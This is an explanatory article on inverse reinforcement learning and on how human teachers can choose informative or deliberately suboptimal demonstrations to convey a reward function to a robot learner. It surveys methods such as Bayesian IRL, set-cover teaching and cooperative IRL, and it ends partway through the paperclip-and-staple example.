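# Teaching reward functions by demonstration: pedagogic and deliberately suboptimal demonstrations

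## How an agent infers a reward function from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine starts with a reward function, a rule that scores how good each state or action is, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL, the machine watches behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) reproduces his statement of it. The learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances and of what the agent senses, along with a model of the physical environment, and must determine what the agent is optimising.

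People can often do a task well without being able to write down what "well" means. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng were both competent drivers but did not believe they could put numbers on those trade-offs, and it is easier to demonstrate them. A machine could simply copy the demonstrations, which roboticists call behaviour cloning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares this with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A cloned driver learns to turn right at one particular intersection, while IRL tries to identify the features of the route that the driver cared about, and so has a better chance of working at a different intersection.

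### A yard with two routes

Suppose a person wants a delivery robot to carry groceries from the gate of a yard to the kitchen door, and shows it the way by walking. One route goes round the edge over four paved squares, and the other cuts across the lawn over two squares of grass. The person takes the paved route. That walk is a demonstration, a sequence of states and actions that a demonstrator produces and a learner observes. Here the demonstrator is the person, who knows the reward function, and the learner is the robot, which has to infer it.

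IRL methods usually describe such a situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). Its states are the situations the walker can be in, here the squares of the yard, and its actions are the moves available in each state, such as turning left at the gate. Transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each next state. For example, a step along dry paving always succeeds, while a step on wet grass might end in a slip one time in ten. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the walker got there. The MDP also has a reward function and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. The sums below assume dry ground, and they leave γ at 1 because the walk to the kitchen is short and always ends at the door.

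A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state (for example, "at the gate turn left, on the paving keep going"). Its value is the total discounted reward it earns on average, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value.

For a yard this small, the reward function could be a table with one number per square. Such a table would be useless in the next yard, so many of the classical methods build the reward out of features instead:

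R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) lists the features of state s, and w gives each feature a weight. In Abbeel and Ng's driving case, the features include whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. In the yard, if every square has a reward of −1 and grass adds a further −3, going round is worth −4 and crossing the lawn is worth 2 × (−1 − 3) = −8. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the value of a whole policy is too. It can be computed by totalling each feature over the states the policy visits, multiplying each total by its weight, and adding the results.

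### Choices as constraints

The robot sees the walk but not the weights. If it assumes that the person walked optimally, it can infer that going around the lawn earned at least as much reward as crossing it would have. If p is the reward for any square and g is the extra reward for grass, then 4p ≥ 2p + 2g, which simplifies to p ≥ g. If the robot already knows that p is −1, it learns that g is −1 or lower. The true value of −3 is consistent with this, but so are −1.5 and −300.

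Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result in one line, which must hold for every action a:

(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is the list of rewards, one per state. Pπ and Pa are tables of transition probabilities, the first for the policy that the learner observed and the second for always taking action a, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γPπ)⁻¹R converts rewards into long-run values, and the difference between the tables compares where the two choices lead. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the demonstrator's action leads somewhere at least as good as a does. Each inequality is linear in R, and together they define a region of possible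 reward functions, any of which explains the behaviour.

The learner still has to choose one set of weights. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert outperforms the best other policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the set of policies to compare against, and repeats until the margin is nearly zero. The learner can then act so that its feature totals come close to the expert's, which guarantees that it earns nearly as much reward as the expert on the demonstrated task, whatever the true weights are. However, Abbeel and Ng state explicitly that their algorithm may never recover the true reward function.

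### Choices as evidence

Constraints cope badly with human error. If the person goes round on Monday and absent-mindedly crosses the lawn on Tuesday, the robot has p ≥ g from one walk and p ≤ g from the other, and the only weights left are those that make the two routes exactly equal. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat actions as evidence instead. Their learner starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function before any demonstration, and updates it by asking how likely each candidate makes the behaviour. This takes a model of imperfect choice:

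P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), summing over every action b open in s

Q(s, a) is the value, under R, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. The rationality parameter β (Ramachandran and Amir write α) sets how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. In the yard, where going round has a value of −4 and the alternative −8, the person goes round 60% of the time at β = 0.1, 88% at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% at β = 2. Doubling every reward and halving β would give the same percentages, so a learner can infer the size of the rewards only if β is fixed some other way.

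For a demonstration D made of the steps (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, the likelihood P(D | R) is the product of the probabilities of the single steps. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the learner's belief after watching:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / Σ P(D | R′) P(R′), summing over every candidate R′

When there are more than a handful of candidate reward functions, the denominator in Bayes' rule is hard to compute. Ramachandran and Amir avoid computing it by sampling reward functions with a method that needs only ratios of posterior probabilities. They also show that Ng and Russell's older algorithm is a special case of the Bayesian approach. When the demonstrator is optimal and the learner sees the full policy, that algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a prior under which most states probably have little reward. In 2007 simulations on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states,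 with good but imperfect demonstrators, the Bayesian learner came substantially closer than Ng and Russell's algorithm to both the true rewards and the best policy.

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assigns probabilities to whole paths. Many distributions over paths would reproduce the feature totals in the demonstrations, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond those totals. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path rises exponentially with its total reward. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first turning, the step-by-step rule gives the lone route 50% and the others 25% each, while maximum entropy gives every route a third.

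Ziebart and colleagues tried both on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips held back for testing, the maximum-entropy prediction shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 77.3% for the step-by-step rule and 72.4% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest road. The gain over the step-by-step rule is small, but Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a later variant of the maximum-entropy approach the most popular formulation of IRL at that time. Neural-network methods also build on the approach, including Guided Cost Learning, which *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) describes as maximum-entropy learning with a neural cost function.

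All these learners assume that the person is doing the task as well as they can, as if the robot were not there. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls this assumption "demonstration by expert". The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models add noise to the person's behavior but otherwise keep the assumption.

### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

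IRL is mathematically ill-posed because the data do not determine a single reward function. Many reward functions share the same optimal policy, and a reward of zero in every state fits any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. Amin and Singh separate the harmless part of this ambiguity from the part that matters. Shifting and rescaling all the rewards is harmless. In a process without an end, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states produce the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in every possible environment, so no experiment could tell them apart.

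The agent cannot tell from this demonstration exactly how large the penalty for grass is, because a person with an extra penalty of 1.5 per square and a person with one of 300 would both walk round this lawn. In a yard where the paved route is ten squares long and the lawn still two, the first person would cut across (−5 against −10) and the second would not.

Noise in the demonstrations can help an observer infer the size of a penalty. An optimal walker always goes round the lawn, whether the extra penalty for grass is 1.5 or 3. A Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 0.5 crosses it on about 38% of walks in the first case and 12% in the second, so an observer who sees enough walks can estimate the penalty from how often the walker strays. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove the general result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*,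 assuming unlimited data. An optimal policy that uses every optimal action is compatible with every reward function that has the same optimal actions. A Boltzmann-rational policy narrows the possibilities much further, to reward functions that differ only by two kinds of change. The first is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. With γ = 1, this means adding a bonus for entering a square and subtracting it on leaving. The second shifts reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping its average the same. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves a similar result for a closely related kind of noisy policy, showing that the learner can choose the value of each state freely and still find a reward function that fits.

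The learner can infer rewards from mistakes only if people err in the way the noise model assumes, and Skalse and colleagues concede that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly Boltzmann-rational. However noisy the demonstrations are, they also carry no information about rewards in states the demonstrator could not have reached.

Add a gravel drive to the yard, running from the kitchen door to the garage. Neither route from the gate touches it. The robot already knows the costs of paving and grass, and it has two candidates left. Under one, gravel costs nothing beyond the usual 1 per square. Under the other it costs 3 extra, like grass. The robot starts at even odds and watches the person go round the lawn. With β = 0.5 both candidates give that walk a probability of 0.88, so the posterior for harmless gravel is

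(0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.5) = 0.5

which is where it began. Ten more walks multiply every term by the same amount and change nothing. Nor does a more careful demonstrator, since a higher β raises both probabilities equally.

This ambiguity doesn't matter for trips to the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that ambiguity is harmless as long as every remaining candidate reward function leads to the same behaviour in the task. But suppose the person now sends the robot from the kitchen to the garage, which it can reach by crossing either three squares of gravel or six of paving.

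| Route to the garage | Gravel harmless | Gravel costs 3 extra | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravel squares | −3 | −12 | −7.5 |
| Six paved squares | −6 | −6 | −6 |

Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner in this position minimises its expected loss by acting on the average of the candidate rewards, so the robot takes the paving. If gravel is harmless, the robot loses 3 on every trip. This loss, from acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one, is its regret. It could have lost 6 by taking the gravel.

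To resolve ambiguity about an agent's rewards, Amin and Singh change its environment. In one of their examples, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x, and the observer cannot tell whether a second square, y, is worth anything to it. When the walls are moved so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that y has value to it. In their simulations on ten-by-ten mazes, where one square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1, the best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square. A learner that can design every environment can determine the rewards, up to units, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

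A delivery robot cannot move the walls, so it can learn only from what the person does in the yard as it is. Neither candidate reward function gives the person a reason to go near the gravel on the way to the kitchen. What would the person have to do differently for the robot to tell the two candidates apart?

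## What makes one optimal demonstration more informative than another

The person could instead walk from the kitchen door to the garage, choosing between three squares of gravel and six of paving. Someone who doesn't mind gravel would take the gravel, and someone who minds it as much as grass would take the paving, so the choice helps the robot tell its two candidate reward functions apart. If the walker is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.5, the robot can't be certain, but one walk over the paving raises its probability that the person minds gravel from 50% to 84%, whereas eleven walks from the gate left it at 50%.

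The person takes an optimal route from the kitchen door and chooses only the starting point with the robot in mind, so the only inconvenience is the extra walk. A pedagogic demonstration is one that someone chooses at least partly for what the learner will infer from it. In the mildest form, the teacher behaves optimally throughout and chooses only the starting point, the environment, and which of several equally good paths to take.

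When the demonstrator makes no mistakes, one measure of how informative a demonstration is is the share of candidate reward functions it rules out. The walk from the gate rules out neither of the robot's two candidates, and the walk from the kitchen rules out one.

### The break-even point

Suppose each step on light ground carries a penalty L and each step on dark ground a penalty D, and the learner knows neither number. The demonstrator can reach the goal by 8 light steps or 3 dark steps, and takes the light path. The learner can infer that 8L ≤ 3D, so the penalty for a dark step is at least 8/3 times the penalty for a light one. If the light path had only 4 steps, the same choice would show only that the ratio is at least 4/3. If it had 2 steps, the choice would show very little, since even someone who slightly preferred dark ground would take the shorter path.

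To turn this into shares, let the learner begin with every pair of costs between 0 and 1 equally likely.

| What the learner sees | What follows for D/L | Candidates ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 light steps chosen over 3 dark | at least 0.67 | 33% |
| 4 light steps chosen over 3 dark | at least 1.33 | 62.5% |
| 8 light steps chosen over 3 dark | at least 2.67 | 81% |
| The same, and then 3 dark steps chosen over 10 light | between 2.67 and 3.33 | 96% |

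The last row shows what a person with a true ratio of 3 would do. To them, the dark path is as bad as nine light steps, so they would choose eight light steps over the dark path, but the dark path over ten light steps. These two choices are informative because both were close. Rejecting an obviously terrible path is less informative, even if it looks decisive, because almost any reward function would have produced the same choice.

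A teacher can create such a fork without adding new paths, by choosing where the demonstration starts. Every starting square on a map has its own pair of routes to the goal, and moving the start a few squares lengthens one and shortens the other. The teacher can therefore look for starting squares where the two routes are nearly even.

### Searching for the best starting points

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) presents a teaching algorithm that does this search. Given the true weights w and a list of possible starting states, it outputs a short set of demonstrations for an IRL learner.

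1. It computes the optimal policy for w, and from that the path a demonstrator would take from each permitted start.
2. It converts each path into constraints like Ng and Russell's, written in terms of features: w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for each step (s, a) of the path and every other action b. Here μ(s, a) lists the discounted feature totals that follow from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The inequality 8L ≤ 3D is a case of this. Each constraint cuts the space of possible weights with a flat surface through the origin and keeps the half-space on one side.
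3. It draws many weight vectors at random from a box and counts how many satisfy every constraint collected so far. That fraction estimates the volume of the region where the true weights could still lie.
4. It adds the path that would lower the fraction most, and repeats the last two steps until the fraction falls below a threshold set by the user.

When several actions are equally good, one start can have many optimal paths. In that case, the algorithm picks the start whose optimal paths are most informative on average, samples some of those paths and keeps the most informative one.

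The fourth step is greedy because it picks the best next path without looking further ahead. Finding the best set would mean checking every combination, and 50 possible starts already give more than two million sets of five. The greedy set cannot be too much worse than the best one, because the share of candidates ruled out is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns. Each demonstration rules out a fixed set of candidates, so earlier demonstrations can reduce the number it newly rules out but never increase it.

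This guarantees that k greedily chosen demonstrations rule out at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best set of k would. Cakmak and Lopes take the guarantee from a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. To see why it holds, suppose the best set rules out a share F, and the greedy algorithm has so far ruled out a share f. Adding the whole best set would bring the total to at least F, so its k members would together add at least F − f. By diminishing returns, at least one of them would add at least (F − f)/k on its own. The greedy step adds at least as much, so it leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the initial gap remains, which is less than 1/e.

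That bound is loose for teaching, because a learner left with a third of its candidates may be unable to do the task. The bound holds exactly only when each start has one optimal path. In simulation, the algorithm did much better than the bound.

Cakmak and Lopes used two small maps with three features each. The first map had a goal in one corner and two kinds of ground, which cost the same in task 1, while dark ground cost more in task 2. The second map had two goals, a star and a diamond, which were worth the same in task 3, while the diamond was worth more in task 4. In tasks 1 and 2, the algorithm stopped after one demonstration. For task 1, it started the demonstration at the farthest square from which both paths to the goal were equally long. For task 2, it chose the square where the extra length of one path just offset the costlier ground on the other. Starting from the task 1 square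 would have taught less in task 2, because a learner could have explained the path by equal costs. In task 3, the good starting squares were midway between the goals, but one demonstration was not enough, because a learner could infer from a path to the star that the person was avoiding the diamond.

The chosen demonstrations were compared with others that also followed the optimal policy but started at random points. To reach a similar performance, the learner needed about 16 times as many random-start demonstrations on tasks 1 and 2, and about 8 times as many on tasks 3 and 4. The chosen demonstrations ruled out all but 16% of the sampled weights in task 1 and all but 0.06% in task 2. The starting point alone clearly made a large difference, but the maps were tiny, so the multiples may not carry over to larger problems.

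### Covering constraints instead of shrinking a volume

The remaining volume is a poor guide to how well the learner will behave. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) treat the choice of demonstrations as a machine teaching problem, where the aim is to find the smallest set of training data that leads a given learner to a chosen model. The learner may recover any non-constant reward function under which the teacher's policy is optimal, not necessarily w. They call the set of these functions the policy's behavioural equivalence class.

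Their smallest example has six cells in two rows of three. The goal is at the top left, the top middle cell is grey and the rest are white. A person who starts at the top right can go straight through the grey cell or go down and around it. With γ = 0.9, going around is better only if

(1 + γ² + γ³) w_white ≥ w_grey

where 1 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.539. Both weights are negative, so grey must cost at least 2.539 times as much as white. That constraint, together with the fact that white cells are not rewarding, defines the entire equivalence class, and one walk from the top right teaches it. A walk from the bottom middle cell compares one grey step with one white step, and shows only that grey is no better than white.

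The volume method makes it hard to decide when to stop. Optimal demonstrations cannot shrink the remaining region below the volume of the equivalence class, so the algorithm never stops if its threshold is lower than that. A threshold well above that volume may end the teaching before the learner can do the task. The right threshold varies by environment. Random sampling also estimates volumes poorly when there are many features.

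Ties can also make the algorithm overconfident. Suppose the person at the fork is indifferent between nine light steps and three dark ones, and demonstrates both. The learner then has 9L ≤ 3D and 9L ≥ 3D, so D is exactly 3L. The weights that satisfy this lie on a line, which has no area. With two kinds of ground that is fine, since the ratio is settled. But if there is a third kind of ground that no demonstration crosses, the remaining weights fill a flat sheet, which has no volume, so the algorithm reports complete certainty even though the third cost could be anything. Brown and Niekum give a grid on which this happens.

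Their own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works from the list of constraints without estimating a volume. It computes all the half-spaces that define the equivalence class and uses linear programming to remove those that the others imply. Then it works out which of the remaining constraints each possible demonstration would establish, and repeatedly adds the demonstration that establishes the most new ones. This is the set-cover problem from computer science, in which the aim is to cover a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible. The algorithm stops when it has covered every constraint, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

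Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features, where each demonstration was a single action in a single state.

| Method | Demonstrations chosen | Average loss | Wrong actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 s |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 s |

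The volume method used fewer demonstrations because it stopped too early. Its learner took the wrong action in almost a fifth of the states even after nearly three hours of computation.

Brown and Niekum state the 1 − 1/e guarantee for set cover too, as a bound on the number of demonstrations, but it applies to how much a fixed number of demonstrations can cover. The standard guarantee for covering every constraint is weaker, and the greedy method may exceed the minimum number of demonstrations by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints.

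### A learner that notices the selection

The learner described so far is literal, meaning it assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. Well-chosen demonstrations still help it. A pragmatic learner assumes that the demonstrator is choosing behaviour in order to teach, so it can also draw conclusions from what the demonstrator did not show.

Brown and Niekum built one by adding a factor to the Bayesian likelihood:

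P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ · gap(D, R)) × Π P(a | s, R)

The product on the right is the ordinary Boltzmann likelihood of the demonstrated actions. To compute the gap, the learner assumes that R is the true reward function, runs SCOT to find the demonstrations that would best teach R, and measures the difference in informativeness between the actual demonstrations and an equal number of SCOT's. A large gap counts against R. λ sets how strongly the learner believes that the teacher chose demonstrations to be informative, and λ = 0 gives the literal learner.

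In one example, the learner sees a single path along a row of orange, white and black cells. Several policies fit the path, and the literal learner considers them all equally likely. The pragmatic learner favours the policy on which orange and black are equally good and both better than white, because a teacher who liked black best would have shown a more instructive path, from the leftmost cell all the way to the right. In a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins, with 50 random reward functions, the pragmatic learner needed fewer demonstrations than the literal one. SCOT chose the demonstrations in that test, so the teacher behaved exactly as the pragmatic learner expected.

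### Teaching in rounds

*Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) describes a teacher that watches the learner and chooses each demonstration in response. The learner uses a maximum-entropy method. After every demonstration, it compares the feature totals of the demonstrated path with those of its own behaviour from the same start, and shifts its weights slightly in the direction of the difference.

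A teacher who knows the learner's current weights and update rule can predict where each possible demonstration would move the weights and pick the one that brings them closest to the target. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations this teacher needs to bring the learner within ε of the teacher's own reward grows only as log(1/ε). Dividing the permitted error by ten therefore requires a fixed number of extra demonstrations, regardless of how good the learner is at the start. The proof assumes that the learner can represent a good enough reward function and that the teacher always has a demonstration that pushes the weights in roughly the right direction.

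They also tried a "black-box" teacher that tests the learner, because few teachers can observe a learner's internal state. Every five rounds, the learner drives from each starting point five times, and the teacher then demonstrates the situation where the learner's reward differs most from its own.

The 2019 simulations used a road with different types of lane. The learner already knew how to avoid cars and stones, and had to learn to stay off grass, keep its distance from pedestrians and stay out of the car-pool lane. It learned to drive well much faster from either the teacher with full knowledge or the black-box teacher than from random demonstrations. The black-box teacher focused on the skills the learner lacked. It outperformed the teacher with full knowledge on the car-pool lane because it targeted lost reward directly, while the other targeted the weights.

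The black-box teacher failed badly when Kamalaruban and colleagues changed the reward so that the car-pool lane was worth +1, or −5 with police present. A learner whose reward is a weighted sum of separate features cannot represent a penalty that depends on two features together. The teacher kept demonstrating this lane because the learner did worst on it, but this had no effect. Over all the lanes, the learner ended up doing worse than one that saw random demonstrations. Adding a squared term to the learner's reward function fixed the problem.

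*Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (Yengera, Devidze and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule for choosing demonstrations that uses only the teacher's and learner's policies, so the teacher needs neither the learner's update rule nor the true reward function. The teacher picks the demonstration with the highest ratio of its probability under the teacher's policy to its probability under the learner's. A path that the teacher would take 90% of the time and the learner 10% of the time scores 9, while one that both would take 90% of the time scores 1. The paper proves that, for a maximum-entropy learner in an environment without chance, the learner's error shrinks about as fast as it does with the all-knowing teacher, again under technical conditions. The rule also suits learners that simply copy behaviour.

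### When the learner sees different features

The car-pool failure happened because the learner had the right features but could not combine them. A learner may also lack the right features. For example, a human driver considers whether a pedestrian looks distracted, but a car may have only distance sensors.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, illustrate this with a row of five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The best policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells, averaging 0.75 per step in the long run. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell, so it sees the teacher soon leave the middle and stay away. It can match that equally well by going left, averaging −0.75. A teacher who gave up some reward and alternated between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour would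 do better in the worst case, because a learner who alternated with the left-hand neighbour instead would average −0.25.

Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity they call teaching risk:

ρ(A; w) = max w · v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

The matrix A turns the true features into those the learner sees. A vector v with Av = 0 is a change in feature totals that the learner cannot detect, and w · v is the resulting change in the true reward. With w scaled to length 1, the risk ranges from 0, when the reward does not depend on anything hidden, to 1, when it depends only on what is hidden. In the row of five cells, the risk is 1 because the one visible cell has a weight of zero. Adding a sensor for the rightmost cell lowers the risk to √(1.5/2.5), or about 0.77, and adding one for the leftmost cell as well lowers it to about 0.45.

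If the learner matches the teacher's feature totals exactly as far as it can see, the difference between their true rewards is at most ρ times the distance between their full feature totals. In simulations on grids with 100 features, the learner usually did much better than this bound, but its results varied more from run to run when the risk was high.

More demonstrations cannot make up for a feature the learner lacks, so Haug and colleagues have the teacher supply features too, each time choosing the one that lowers the risk most. This might mean giving a robot a new sensor or pointing out something a human pupil had overlooked. In grids with a few valuable cells and a few obstacles, the first feature chosen was usually for a valuable cell or an obstacle. The method clearly beat adding features at random. A rival method that simulated the learner's training for every possible feature did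 slightly better, but it took far longer and required knowledge of the learner's algorithm.

### More than one environment

Some reward functions cannot be told apart in a given environment, whatever the teacher does there. If all the gravel in a yard lies in the shade, the robot cannot tell a dislike of gravel from a dislike of shade, but a second yard with sunny gravel would let it. Amin and Singh had an observer redesign the environment to resolve such ambiguity. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, let the teacher choose the environments. They prove that if paths in a second environment can differ in ways that no combination of paths in the first can reproduce, then feedback in the second would rule out some wrong reward function that even unlimited feedback in the first could not.

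They also compare demonstrations with other kinds of feedback. A person can say which of two paths is better, correct a path, or press an emergency stop. With five pieces of feedback of one kind, demonstrations left the smallest region of possible weights, because an optimal path counts as better than every alternative from the same start. With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the smallest region, because demonstrations show only what is best. A person who would avoid both gravel and grass never demonstrates which they would rather cross, but they can say so when comparing two paths.

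Larian and colleagues' algorithm extends set cover to two levels by first picking the environments that offer the most new constraints and then picking the feedback within them. They tested it on two sets of 50 small grid environments, one plain and one with lava to avoid, and held out 10 environments from each set for testing. The rewards that the learner inferred from this teaching gave no regret in the held-out plain grids and almost none in the held-out lava grids. The same amount of feedback, spread at random, left regret in both. With demonstrations, the algorithm used an average of 4.3 plain environments and random teaching used 5.2, so the algorithm's advantage came mostly from which environments and feedback it chose, rather than the number of environments it used.

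A person can sometimes create a second environment by moving objects in the room. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) addresses the ambiguity of correcting a robot arm by pushing it. Someone who pushes the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could have been the reason for the push. In the paper's method, the robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. If the person moves the laptop, the motion stays the same, so only the laptop can explain the edit.

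In one test, a cup stood beside the laptop, but the person cared only about the laptop. None of the learners could identify which object mattered from corrections to the arm. When the person instead made edits that moved the laptop away, a learner with hand-built descriptions of each object's position relative to the robot came close to the right answer. Learners that had to infer such relations marked too wide an area as forbidden. Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections and edits themselves, and have not yet studied whether other people would think of moving the laptop.

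### What the teacher has to know

Nearly all of these teaching algorithms need the true reward function as input, but anyone who could give SCOT the reward weights could give them directly to the robot. Haug and colleagues make the same point, noting that a teacher who could teach any feature would simply teach the reward function. A person who demonstrates a task usually knows its reward function only implicitly, as Abbeel and Ng did with driving. The algorithms are more useful for showing how few demonstrations could be enough, for tutoring people, and as a source of advice. Cakmak and Lopes, for instance, turned their algorithm into a few sentences of instructions for human teachers.

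The teacher must also know the learner. In *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, Lopes and Melo (2019) studied when one set of demonstrations can teach two learners with different abilities, such as a person who can hold a toothbrush and toothpaste at once and a person who can't. They prove that this works only if the true reward function gives both learners the same optimal policy. In their simulated tooth-brushing task, the learners lost an average of 4% of the achievable reward when both saw the demonstration designed for one of them, and 50% when both saw the demonstration designed for the other.

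SCOT's guarantee depends on the assumption that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. This assumption is least safe at the forks these methods select, where the paths are close in value. Suppose the person whose reward is −3 for a dark step and −1 for a light step is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.5. Offered 4 light steps or 3 dark ones, they take the worse path 8% of the time. At the more informative fork, with 8 light steps, they take it 38% of the time, and a learner that treats choices as strict constraints then permanently rules out the true reward function. A learner that allows for noise avoids this but learns less from each close choice.

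The person with the groceries may not be able to choose where the route starts. If every delivery begins at the gate and ends at the kitchen door, they can teach the robot about gravel only by taking a worse route.

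## Why giving up some reward can teach more

Suppose gravel is harmless. The person walks round the lawn to the kitchen door as usual, but first takes one step onto the gravel drive and one step back, which lowers their reward by 2. If the robot assumes a Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 0.5, it gives this detour a probability of 27% for someone who doesn't mind gravel, but only 7.6% for someone who minds it as much as grass, because the detour would lower that person's reward by 5. Starting from even odds, the robot now gives a probability of 78% to harmless gravel. Averaged over its two candidate reward functions, the gravel route to the garage is worth about −5 and the paved route −6, so the robot takes the gravel. This gains 3 in reward on every trip, so a single trip makes up for the detour.

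This detour is a deliberately suboptimal demonstration, in which the person knowingly gives up task reward to convey information. Ordinary IRL treats the detour as a mistake because it models a person who cares only about getting to the kitchen. To explain why a sensible person would take the detour, the model has to include what the robot does afterwards.

### One reward, two players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed such a model in 2016, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It is a game between a human and a robot who share one reward function. The reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ, such as the weights on paving, grass and gravel. The starting state and θ are drawn from a prior that both players know, but only the human learns the value of θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, observe each other's action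 and receive the same reward.

In the game, the human has a reason to teach because the robot's later actions add to the human's reward, and the robot has a reason to learn because it is rewarded only for serving the human. Neither gets a separate bonus for teaching or learning. This reward structure also avoids a problem with plain IRL. A robot that watches someone in the morning might infer that they want coffee and, if it adopted the inferred reward as its own, get coffee for itself. In CIRL, the robot is rewarded when the person gets coffee.

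The apprenticeship version splits the game into a learning phase, in which the human and the robot take turns acting, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. A best response is the policy that earns the most reward given the other player's policy. If the human always demonstrates optimally, the robot's best response is to infer a posterior over θ by IRL and then, in deployment, to maximise reward for the mean θ. The robot gets no further evidence in deployment, so its belief stays fixed and Ramachandran and Amir's averaging result applies, as it did when the robot crossed the paving.

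So IRL is the right reply to an optimal demonstrator. Is an optimal demonstration the right thing to show an IRL robot?

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain this with a game about making office supplies. The human's preference θ lies between 0 and 1. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, so at θ = 0.49 a staple is worth slightly more. The human acts once, making two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot sees this and then acts once, making 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. Before the demonstration, the robot considers every θ equally likely.

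An optimal demonstrator makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. Likewise, if it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5. Then 90 of either item are worth 45 and 50 of each are still worth 50, so it makes 50 of each.

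A human with θ = 0.49 who can predict all this has three options:

| Demonstration | What the robot makes | Worth of demonstration | Worth of robot's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 1.02 | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 1.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 0.98 | 44.10 | 45.08 |

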